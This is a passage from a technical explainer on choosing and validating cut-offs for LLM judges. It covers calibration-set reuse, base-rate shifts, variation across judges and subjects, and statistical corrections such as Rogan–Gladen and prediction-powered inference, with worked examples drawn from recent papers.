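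Kim and colleagues measured the F1 of 0.891 on the same 300 labels they used to choose the cut-off. This tends to inflate the result, because the chosen cut-off fits chance variation in the sample as well as the real pattern. The effect is probably small with a single cut-off and 300 labels, but it can be much larger with a flexible method such as isotonic regression, which can fit many steps.

The remedy is to fit the cut-off on one set of labels and test it on another. With 300 labels, a researcher could fit on 200 and report sensitivity and specificity for the other 100. If that leaves too few labels for fitting, the researcher can use cross-validation instead, which involves dividing the labels into, say, five groups, fitting the cut-off on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this until each group has been the test group once.

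Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges this way and kept all the answers to a task in the same group. Otherwise, the fit could have benefited from other answers to the tasks it was tested on. The equivalent in a factual benchmark is to keep all replies to a question in the same group.

Some labels are more useful than others for choosing a cut-off. In the thousand-answer example, a few labels are enough to show that an answer with a score of 1 is probably wrong. The decision depends mostly on the answers that scored 3, but a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about 16 of them. If 8 of those were correct, the 95% interval for the share correct would be about 28% to 72%. That range includes both the 50% needed to accept these answers if false accepts and false rejects are equally bad, and the 67% needed if false accepts are twice as bad.

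Suppose the researcher instead labels 50 threes, 20 fours and 10 answers at each other score. If 26 of the threes are correct, the interval narrows to about 39% to 65%. That is narrow enough to justify failing the threes if a false accept is twice as bad as a false reject. If the two errors are equally bad, the interval is still too wide to choose between the two cut-offs, but they lead to nearly the same number of mistakes.

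With uneven sampling, the share correct at each score is still a fair estimate, but totals over the whole sample are not. In this sample, about 54 of the 100 labelled answers would be correct, not 60. Answers scored 3 would make up almost half of the correct ones, so the sensitivity at τ = 4 would appear to be about 48% when it is really 80%.

To fix this, each labelled answer has to count for the number of answers it represents. Each of the 50 labelled threes represents 164/50, or about 3.3, of the thousand answers, and each of the 10 labelled fives represents 31.6. With these weights, the estimates of base rate and sensitivity are right on average. But because each labelled five counts for so many answers, one wrong label among them can shift the result by three points. Taking all the labels from the middle of the scale is a poor choice for someone who needs both a cut-off and an accurate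 sensitivity.

Kim and colleagues say they selected their 300 answers by "adaptive importance sampling", which means drawing some items more often than others. Their formula for F1 has no weights to correct for this. If the sampling was uneven in a way that affected the scores, the cut-off of 0.66 suits the calibration set better than it suits the benchmark.

### Pass marks in examinations

Exam designers have dealt with cut-offs for much longer. In the United States, an organisation that runs a high-stakes test, such as one for a professional licence, needs a standard-setting study to defend its pass mark in court. The study usually involves a panel of 5 to 15 experts.

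In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this person would get each question right. If the experts' average estimates for a three-question test are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass mark is their sum, 1.9 out of 3. The method doesn't carry over well to LLM judges, because it sets a pass mark for a person's total over many questions, while a judge's cut-off applies to a single answer.

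The contrasting-groups method is much closer. Without using the test, experts divide candidates into those who are competent and those who aren't. The pass mark goes where the two groups' score distributions cross. For a judge, the two groups are the correct and incorrect answers. In the thousand-answer example, 14% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones scored 3, while 30% and 11% scored 4. The distributions cross between those scores, so τ = 4, which is also the cut-off that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. If we compare numbers of answers instead of percentages, slightly more correct than incorrect answers scored 3 (84 and 80), so the cut-off is 3, the same as when both kinds of error count equally.

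Sometimes the law sets the pass mark. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on German law, mostly with cases in the style of university and state examinations. German law examiners score solutions from 0 to 18 and pass those with 4 points or more, and the benchmark uses the same rule.

Nagl and colleagues call this pass mark statutory. Justizportal Niedersachsen's *Verordnung über eine Noten- und Punkteskala* (1981), the text of the federal grading ordinance, defines 4 to 6 points as work that still meets average requirements despite its flaws, but it doesn't state a rule for passing. Other laws set pass rules. For example, *JAG aktuell*, the text of a German state law on legal training, requires students to have an overall result of at least 4.00 points and at least one written paper with 4.00 or more to pass the university part of the examination.

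The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, first awards up to 100 raw points across ten criteria, then converts the total to the 18-point scale using a table in its prompt. A total of 39 to 49 becomes grade 3, and 50 to 53 becomes grade 4. The cut-off on the raw total is therefore 50, which comes from the benchmark's prompt, not from the ordinance.

Nagl and colleagues tested the judge's verdicts against three independent human reviews of each of 45 solutions. The judge's average score differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 raw points, but its scores on individual solutions differed from the reviewers' mean by 10.8 points on average. Agreement on pass or fail had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, and the highest and lowest of their three scores for a solution were typically 23.9 points apart.

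The same pass mark can therefore be easier or harder to reach depending on the judge. On solutions written by language models, the lenient judges in the study scored 6 to 18 raw points higher than the human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 51.5 raw points on the published exam cases, and half of its solutions passed. A judge that scored every solution six points higher would also pass those that now score from 44 to 49. Subtracting each judge's average leniency or strictness largely removed the differences between the judges' pass rates.

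In examinations of this kind, the pass mark is partly a decision about how good is good enough. Experts can disagree about it, and a legislature can settle it. On an objective task, each answer is right or wrong before anyone grades it. If the school has 400 pencils left, 390 is the wrong answer, and no panel or legislature can change that. People can still decide how serious each kind of mistake is. Labelled answers can then show that one cut-off is better than another, or that the judge isn't accurate enough for any of them.

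## Whether a fitted cut-off holds for other judges, subjects and data

The cut-off of 0.66 in ObjexMT comes from one judge, GPT-4.1, and one set of 300 labelled answers. Anyone who reuses it with a newer judge or on harder conversations assumes that a given score still means the same thing, which can be false even if the judge stays the same.

### Harder questions, same judge

In the thousand-answer example, 600 answers were correct. Suppose the same model now answers a thousand harder questions and gets only 200 right, so the base rate falls from 60% to 20%. The judge still gives each score to the same percentage of correct answers and the same percentage of incorrect ones. For example, it gives a 4 to 30% of the correct answers and 11% of the incorrect ones, as before.

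| Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share correct, hard questions | Share correct, original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 320 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 28 | 160 | 15% | 51% |
| 4 | 60 | 88 | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 76% | 95% |

With τ = 3, the judge passes 188 correct answers and 280 incorrect ones, a pass rate of 46.8%. With τ = 4, it passes 160 correct and 120 incorrect, a rate of 28.0%. True accuracy fell by 40 points on the hard questions, but the pass rate fell by only 23.6 points at τ = 3 and 26.0 at τ = 4, which makes the model look better on those questions than it is.

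The change in the share correct at each score is easiest to follow with odds, the number of correct answers for each incorrect one:

odds that an answer with score s is correct = π / (1 − π) × (share of correct answers with score s) / (share of incorrect answers with score s)

For a score of 4, the last fraction is 0.30 / 0.11, or 2.73, on both sets of questions. On the original questions, π / (1 − π) is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds are 4.09, a probability of 80%. On the hard questions, it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds are 0.68, a probability of about 40%.

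If false accepts and false rejects are equally bad, only a score of 5 now reaches the required 50%, so the best cut-off moves from 3 to 5. Keeping τ = 3 would produce 292 wrong verdicts, compared with 132 at τ = 5. The cut-off with the highest F1 also moves, from 3 to 4. The cut-off that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity stays at 4, because neither quantity depends on the base rate.

A cut-off fitted on easy questions can therefore be wrong on hard ones, even if the judge behaves the same way on both. It can also be too strict on questions easier than those it was fitted on. If 90% of answers were correct, an answer scored 2 would have a 59% chance of being correct, so the best cut-off would fall to 2 if both kinds of error mattered equally.

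Someone who knows the new base rate can adjust the old probabilities without new labels. Here π / (1 − π) fell from 1.5 to 0.25, so each answer's odds of being correct fall to a sixth of their old value. An answer now needs an old calibrated probability of 6/7, or about 86%, to have an even chance of being correct.

Someone who doesn't know that the base rate has changed will also get the overall accuracy wrong. Averaging the old calibrated probabilities over the new answers gives 40%, when the true figure is 20%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this weakness by varying the balance of the two labels in the calibration set but not in the test data. Correcting the pass rate with the judge's error rates was more robust to the shift than calibrating the scores. Without a shift, calibrating the scores gave the smaller typical error, 0.009 compared with 0.032.

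All of this assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues also assume this in a simulation where half of the test answers are correct and the share of correct answers in the calibration set varies from 25% to 75%.

Real questions probably get harder in less simple ways. Wrong answers to hard questions may look more convincing, and the judge may be unable to solve those questions. If the share of incorrect answers that score 4 doubled from 11% to 22%, an answer with that score would have only a 25% chance of being correct.

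### One cut-off, several judges

Judges differ greatly in how far apart they score right and wrong answers. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) measured the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers for 17 judges, using a five-point scale and normalised scores. The gap ranged from 11.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 82.9 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Switching to a scale with a shifted range of numbers changed normalised scores by an average of 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 41.3 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The gap between Llama-3.1-70B's scores for correct and incorrect answers was 23.9 points, so the choice of scale affected its scores more than correctness did. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

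*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows how this can affect a pass rate, although its main purpose was to test whether signals inside a language model track the correctness of its answers or only the model's own opinion of them. Lu had four models answer maths questions and questions about which actor played a film role, then asked each model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No".

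Lu removed uncertain cases by keeping only answers with a probability of at least τ or at most 1 − τ. With τ = 0.8, this filter kept 92.4% of Qwen2.5-14B's maths answers but only 14.0% of OLMo-3-7B's. Qwen's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while many of OLMo's were near 0.5.

Lu's published counts also show what would happen if the probability were used as a graded score with an ordinary cut-off. Lu picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so the true accuracy is 50% in every row of the table.

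| Model | Subject | Kept by the 0.8 filter | Pass rate at τ = 0.5 | Pass rate at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths | 92.4% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films | 95.6% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths | 87.9% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films | 86.4% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 50.7% | 38.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films | 78.6% | 25.7% | 15.8% |
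| OLMo-3-7B | maths | 14.0% | 64.7% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | films | 45.9% | 49.9% | 16.8% |

With τ = 0.8, the pass rate in maths ranges from 5.1% to 74.5% depending on the judge. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 barely changes Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts but turns most of OLMo's passes into fails. Both Qwen models give extreme scores, yet one passes far too few maths answers and the other far too many. A cut-off may therefore not carry over even between judges from the same family.

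The subject matters too. At τ = 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B passed 72% of its wrong maths answers and 41% of its wrong film answers.

These are small models judging their own answers without a reference, and Lu used only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Strong judges with reference answers should do much better. Each model also judged a different set of answers, so some of the variation comes from the answers.

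### Prompts, datasets and systems in entity alignment

Entity alignment is the task of deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one database might have an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious*, and another might have an entry for the whole film series. These records should not be matched, even though they have the same name.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) had three judges score such decisions from 0 to 10, using a detailed prompt with eight reasoning steps and a short prompt with no guidance. It tested every cut-off from 5 to 9. The table shows the results for one alignment system on pairs from DBpedia and Wikidata, two general-knowledge databases. The best cut-off is the one with the highest F1.

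| Judge | Prompt | Best cut-off | F1 at that cut-off | Recall at τ = 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | detailed | 5 | 0.662 | 26.4% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o-mini | short | 5 | 0.649 | 84.0% | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | detailed | 5 | 0.648 | 47.9% | 0.445 |
| GPT-4o | short | 5 | 0.660 | 72.8% | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | detailed | 5 | 0.659 | 49.6% | 0.292 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 5 to 8 (tied) | 0.644 | 93.6% | 0.439 |

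The best cut-off appears stable only because 5 was the lowest value tried and passes nearly every case. About half of the cases were positive, so passing every case would give an F1 of about 0.667, and none of the fitted cut-offs scores higher than that.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal class a judge as discriminating if its AUROC is above 0.6, inverted if it is below 0.45, and close to chance in between. By that standard, the judge is close to chance in one row of the table and inverted in five. For a second alignment system, NeuSymEA, and a simpler version of it, they tested 24 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset in which the judge saw the system's decision. The judge was close to chance in five of these and inverted in the other 19.

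The paper concludes that judges tend to rationalise the decision they see, but its results may have another explanation. In each test, half of the 500 decisions were "match" and the other half were random pairs labelled "no match", which is almost always right. The main system, EasyEA, finds the right match about 81% of the time on this dataset, so roughly 90% of the decisions should have been correct. A cut-off that passes nearly everything should then have a precision near 90%, but the reported precision is about 50%, the same as the share of "match" decisions.

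The AUROC may therefore show whether "match" decisions score higher than "no match" decisions, not whether right decisions score higher than wrong ones. If so, a low value could mean that the judge correctly gave high scores to the easy "no match" decisions. The judges' scores also correlated with the two researchers' scores on 102 pairs, at 0.86 to 0.92, which would be surprising if the judges confused right decisions with wrong ones.

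The study gives more convincing evidence that a cut-off doesn't carry over between set-ups. At τ = 9, switching GPT-4o-mini from the detailed prompt to the short one raises recall from 26% to 84%. With the detailed prompt and EasyEA's decisions, Claude's recall at τ = 9 is 49.6% on DBpedia and Wikidata but 2.8% on pairs of medical terms.

How well a judge's scores separate correct from incorrect decisions also depends on which system made the decisions. On pairs from DBpedia and YAGO, another general database, GPT-4o with the detailed prompt had an AUROC of 0.783 for EasyEA and 0.243 for NeuSymEA.

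Ravideshik and Kejriwal also hid the decision and asked each model how confident it was that the two records matched. For the system in the table, the best cut-offs were 6, 5 and 5, with F1 scores from 0.954 to 0.992. When scores separate the two groups this well, a small error in the cut-off has little effect. But this prompt asks the model to do the matching itself, so the improvement doesn't show that hiding the decision makes the model a better judge.

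### Different subjects

*Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) describes a classifier trained to predict which questions a large school-testing programme will reject. The classifier uses the question's text and a short critique by a language model, not a judge's rating, but it outputs a probability, so it can show how one cut-off behaves in two subjects.

| Cut-off | Subject | Rejected questions that it flags | Accepted questions that it leaves alone |
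|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | maths | 77% | 79% |
| 0.5 | English | 49% | 83% |
| 0.25 | maths | 91% | 56% |
| 0.25 | English | 88% | 31% |

At 0.5, the classifier catches about three-quarters of the bad maths questions but only half of the bad English ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 nearly closes that gap, but the classifier then flags 69% of the good English questions. A separate cut-off for English could change the balance between these errors, but it couldn't make the classifier as accurate as it is in maths, where its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.72 in English.

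Training a separate model for each subject made little difference. Maeda and Lu suggest that many English questions may have failed because the classifier didn't see their reading passages. If so, the remedy is to supply the passages rather than adjust the cut-off.

A correction fitted in one field can also fail in another. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of two judges on 242 customer-service conversations, about half from retail and half from telecoms. For each measure of quality, they considered a linear correction, which multiplies the judge's score by one number and adds another.

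To see where this correction might work, they correlated human and judge scores across ten measures. In retail, the correlation was 0.912 for GPT-4.1 and 0.943 for GPT-5, so they consider the correction well supported there. In telecoms, it was only 0.295 for GPT-4.1 and 0.592 for GPT-5.

One of the ten measures, the number of turns an agent needs to recover from a mistake, inflates this contrast because its average in the retail human scores is about 2.5, while the others are all below 1. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecoms. The correlations are still higher in retail, but ten averages from each of two fields can't show how well a correction would work on individual conversations.

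The problem is clearer in one of the ten measures, the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent takes only after the customer confirms. In retail, the human average was 0.694 and the average from the judge, GPT-4.1, was 0.511, so multiplying the judge's score by 1.36 would make the two match. In telecoms, the same correction would raise GPT-4.1's score from 0.199 to 0.27, still far below the human score of 0.993.

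Some cut-offs carry over to new datasets. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested methods that score the individual claims in a long answer. When the scoring method stayed the same, a cut-off fitted on one dataset and used on another gave an F1 within 0.028 of the F1 from a cut-off fitted on the new dataset. Moving a cut-off between scoring methods on the same dataset sometimes failed badly. A change of dataset is therefore a reason to check the cut-off, but not always to replace it.

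### Different systems

Benchmarks often use one calibration set for every system they compare. This is safe only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose systems A and B both get 60% of answers right, and the judge has a specificity of 85% for both. If its sensitivity is 80% for A but 70% for B, A's pass rate is 54% and B's is 48%, a six-point gap due entirely to the judge's lower sensitivity for B.

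*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that this shortcut can distort accuracy estimates when the judge's error rates differ even moderately between systems. Comparisons between systems were distorted more than estimates for single systems. A calibration set for a ranking should therefore include answers from every system, with enough labels to check the judge's errors on each one.

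### When to fit the cut-off again

A cut-off should be refitted whenever the judge model, its version, the prompt wording or the scale changes. The labelled answers are still valid, because changing the judge doesn't change which answers are correct. The new judge only has to score the same answers, which takes little effort compared with labelling them.

Companies can update a model they host without changing its name, so users may not notice the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, recommends using a dated version where one exists and having the judge rescore a fixed set of answers on a schedule. A shift in the distribution of those scores is a reason to recalibrate. The study also found that a judge's severity varied between collections of essays, although it treats that result as exploratory.

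A change in subject, question difficulty or system calls for new labels, because the old labels describe different answers. Rescoring the fixed set can't reveal these changes, since the judge may score the old answers exactly as before even when a 4 means something quite different on the new ones.

A small sample is often enough to detect a large change. Suppose someone labels 40 of the new answers that scored 4 and finds 16 correct. The 95% interval for the share correct is about 26% to 55%, which rules out the old figure of 80%. Choosing the new cut-off would take more labels, because the interval includes 50%.

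## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A calibration set can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as to choose a cut-off. With these estimates, a researcher can convert the pass rate into an estimate of the share of answers that are actually correct.

### Solving for the true rate

The pass-rate formula gives p from the base rate π, the sensitivity q1 and the specificity q0. After an evaluation, the researcher has p and wants π. Collecting the terms that contain π gives:

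p = (1 − q0) + π · (q0 + q1 − 1)

If no answers were correct, the judge would still pass a share 1 − q0 of them. Each point of true accuracy then adds q0 + q1 − 1 points to the pass rate, which is Youden's J again. To recover π, subtract the first amount and divide by J:

π = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

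In the thousand-answer example, the pass rate is 70.4% at τ = 3 and 54.0% at τ = 4. The correction gives (0.704 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.59 = 60% at τ = 3 and (0.540 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65 = 60% at τ = 4. Both match the true rate, so if the error rates are known, the corrected estimate doesn't depend on the cut-off.

The match is exact only because these error rates come from the same thousand answers. Normally the researcher has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose the sample contains 100 correct answers and the judge passes 76 of them at τ = 4 instead of the expected 80. A difference that large often arises by chance, but it moves the corrected rate from 60% to 64%.

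### What the correction costs

The variance of the corrected rate has three sources. With n answers in the evaluation, and m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers in the calibration set, it is approximately:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + π² · q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms represent the uncertainty in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. Dividing by J² enlarges all three. The table applies the formula to the example with 100 labelled answers of each kind.

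| Cut-off | Pass rate | Youden's J | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 | 82.8% | 0.38 | 60% | ± 12.6 points |
| τ = 3 | 70.4% | 0.59 | 60% | ± 9.3 points |
| τ = 4 | 54.0% | 0.65 | 60% | ± 9.7 points |
| τ = 5 | 31.6% | 0.46 | 60% | ± 14.6 points |

The uncorrected pass rate at τ = 4 has an interval of only ± 3.1 points (51% to 57%), but the true rate lies outside it. The corrected interval is three times as wide and contains the true rate. Even after correction, a poor cut-off makes the estimate less precise.

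Grading more answers with the judge doesn't help much. At τ = 4, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would only narrow the interval from ± 9.7 to ± 8.4 points.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for LLM judges. To make its interval more reliable in small samples, they add a few imaginary passes and fails to each count. For the example at τ = 4, their interval runs from about 51% to 70%.

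They tested the correction in simulations where the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true pass rates, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

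### Dividing the labels between right and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of answer. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when:

m0 ≈ m1 · (1/p − 1) · √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

When the pass rate is low, the calibration set needs more incorrect answers, because false accepts make up more of the passes. On the hard questions from the previous section, where 20% of answers were correct and the pass rate at τ = 4 was 28%, the rule assigns 138 of 200 labels to incorrect answers and 62 to correct ones. This narrows the interval to ± 9.0 points, compared with ± 9.9 for an equal split. If the error rates are unknown, the researcher can first estimate them by labeling a few answers of each kind, for instance ten.

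Researchers don't know whether an answer is correct until they label it. If 20% of answers are correct, finding 62 correct ones by random sampling takes about 310 labels. Researchers could save effort by writing wrong answers themselves, but the judge might detect invented mistakes more easily than real ones.

### When labels alone do better

Someone with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that are correct. In the example, this gives an interval of ± 6.8 points if the labelled answers are a random sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction at τ = 4 gives ± 9.5 points with the same 200 labels, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise here.

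Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction helps, assuming an unlimited number of judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Just above that level, the correction helps only when roughly half the answers are correct. At 90%, it helps when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

They then measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. None was accurate enough to beat using labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a judge with a reference answer on an objective task has a better chance of reaching 90%.

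The correction can also disturb a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by the share of Chatbot Arena votes they won, treating the human votes as correct. They split the data at random 100 times and counted how often each method recovered the exact order.

| Judge | Share of data with labels | Order recovered from raw verdicts | Order recovered after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
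| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never gave the right order, so correcting them could not make the result worse. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts usually gave the right order. Correcting them gave it less often, because the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates had a larger effect than the bias that the correction removed. With four times as many labels, the corrected verdicts gave the right order more often than the raw ones.

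### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample. The researcher labels a random sample of answers, and the judge grades both the sample and the rest:

estimate = y + λ · (p − p_L)

Here y is the share of labelled answers that are correct, p_L is the judge's pass rate on those same answers, and p is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. If p is higher than p_L, the labelled answers were probably a little worse than the rest, so the estimate rises above y by an amount that depends on λ. Plain PPI uses λ = 1, and a refinement called PPI++ uses the value that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

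*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J. The methods therefore differ only in how strongly they adjust for a difference between the two pass rates. The table compares them at τ = 4, with 200 labelled answers to the original questions. The intervals also use the judge's grades for 1,000 unlabelled answers to the same kind of question. The last column uses its grades for answers to the hard questions, where the true rate is 20%.

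| Method | λ | 95% interval, same questions | Estimate for the hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ± 6.8 points | 60% |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | ± 5.5 points | 46% |
| PPI | 1 | ± 6.6 points | 34% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | ± 9.5 points | 20% |

When the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source, any difference between their pass rates is due to chance, and a large λ amplifies it. If the new questions really are harder, the difference is real, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the only one of the four that fully reflects it.

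This explains why two papers on the same problem give opposite advice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume a single source and prove that PPI then has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which barely narrows down a number between 0 and 100. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

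Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because people often collect a calibration set once and reuse it on data with a different base rate. In their simulation of this, it was the only method tested that stayed unbiased. PPI++ is the better choice for someone who can label a fresh random sample of the answers under evaluation. Rogan–Gladen makes sense for an old calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

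### Using the grades without a cut

PPI doesn't need verdicts, because the judge's average score can replace both pass rates in the formula, and λ adjusts for the difference in scale. In the thousand-answer example, replacing each score with its calibrated probability narrows the PPI++ interval from ± 5.5 to ± 5.2 points. The cut-off therefore loses some information, but not much: the 200 labels are as precise as about 300 labels alone when combined with verdicts at τ = 4, and as about 340 when combined with calibrated scores.

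In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used PPI this way to evaluate an Amazon shopping search for customers in India. They wanted to know what share of the top results were relevant to each query. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, marked each result as relevant or irrelevant and described its confidence in words, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". Divekar and Majumder turned these phrases into scores from 0 to 1 and calibrated them with isotonic regression.

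On a public set of shopping queries with known labels, 30 labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Sonnet's scores on 300 unlabelled queries lowered it to 3.45, and adding scores on 3,000 lowered it to 3.67, about the same as having 44 to 50 labelled queries. For 60,000 unlabelled queries, Divekar and Majumder's paper gives two conflicting figures, 3.50 and 4.45, and the second would mean no improvement. They conclude that beyond about 100 unlabelled queries for each labelled one, it is better to label more queries.

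The real application had 100 labelled queries and 8,400 unlabelled ones. People had marked some results as partly relevant, so the researchers calculated everything twice. The table shows the estimates for the top four results of the existing search. The published percentages include a disguised baseline, so only the differences between them are informative.

| Partly relevant results count as | Labels alone | Judge's average score | Judge's scores cut at 0.5 | PRECISE |
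|---|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevant | 61.1% | 74.9% | 82.0% | 55.3% |
| relevant | 93.0% | 74.9% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

Cutting the judge's scores at 0.5 raises the judge's own estimate by seven points. PRECISE avoids that cut, but its estimate moves by 34 points depending on how people treat a partly relevant result. A correction makes the judge's figure match the labels, so people have to settle where "correct" begins when they write the labels. They will have little to dispute in arithmetic, but more in a reply such as "Yorkshire".

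Divekar and Majumder also used PRECISE to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries, and a live test later confirmed the choice. This gives PRECISE only limited support, because the 100 labels without any judge gave the same winner. With the stricter labels, the winner also led by only 0.9 points on the top four results and trailed slightly on the top result alone.

A simpler method uses the scores only to decide which answers to label. The researcher groups answers by score, labels the same fraction of each group and averages the labels. In the thousand-answer example, 200 labels would cover 34 answers scored 1, 25 scored 2, 33 scored 3, 45 scored 4 and 63 scored 5. This prevents the sample from containing too many high or low scores by chance, an imbalance that accounts for most of what PPI would have adjusted for.

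*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preference data and on answers that had to be supported by cited evidence. Once the answers were divided into ten groups by score, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in the main tests. The paper recommends starting with the grouped sample. Labelling more answers in the groups where the judge seemed unsure sometimes helped more, but it made the results worse when the judge was confident and people disagreed with each other.

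### Where the correction breaks down

Reusing an old calibration set assumes that the judge's error rates still hold, but they can change with the subject or the system being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

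| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. The paper recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

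The interval is wide because the correction divides by J. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.5 points in the corrected rate when J = 0.65, and 11 points when J = 0.09. If J is exactly 0, so that q0 + q1 = 1, the pass rate contains no information about π. PPI++ is less affected because its λ shrinks towards 0 along with J, so the labels increasingly determine the estimate.

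The corrected rate can also be negative when the observed pass rate is very low. With a specificity of 85%, a judge passes 15% of incorrect answers on average. If a system's pass rate is 12%, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.15) / 0.65, or −5%. Researchers usually report 0 instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The judge wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so any observed rate below 3.2% becomes 0. But with only 94 pairs, the true false-accept rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If the judge calls 5% of pairs similar, the true share could therefore be zero or a few per cent.

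*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge reported none, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. When the observed rate is 0, the correction formula gives 0 or less whatever the judge's error rates are. The paper concludes that someone who has only the judge's 0% can't put any upper limit on the true defect rate.

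Even when the correction works perfectly, it fixes only the overall pass rate. At τ = 4 in the thousand-answer example, the corrected rate is 60%, but the judge has still passed 60 wrong answers and failed 120 right ones, and the calculation doesn't identify them. The correction is enough for a benchmark that reports one number per model, but it doesn't help a company that sends every passed answer to a customer.

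### How many labels a judge can save

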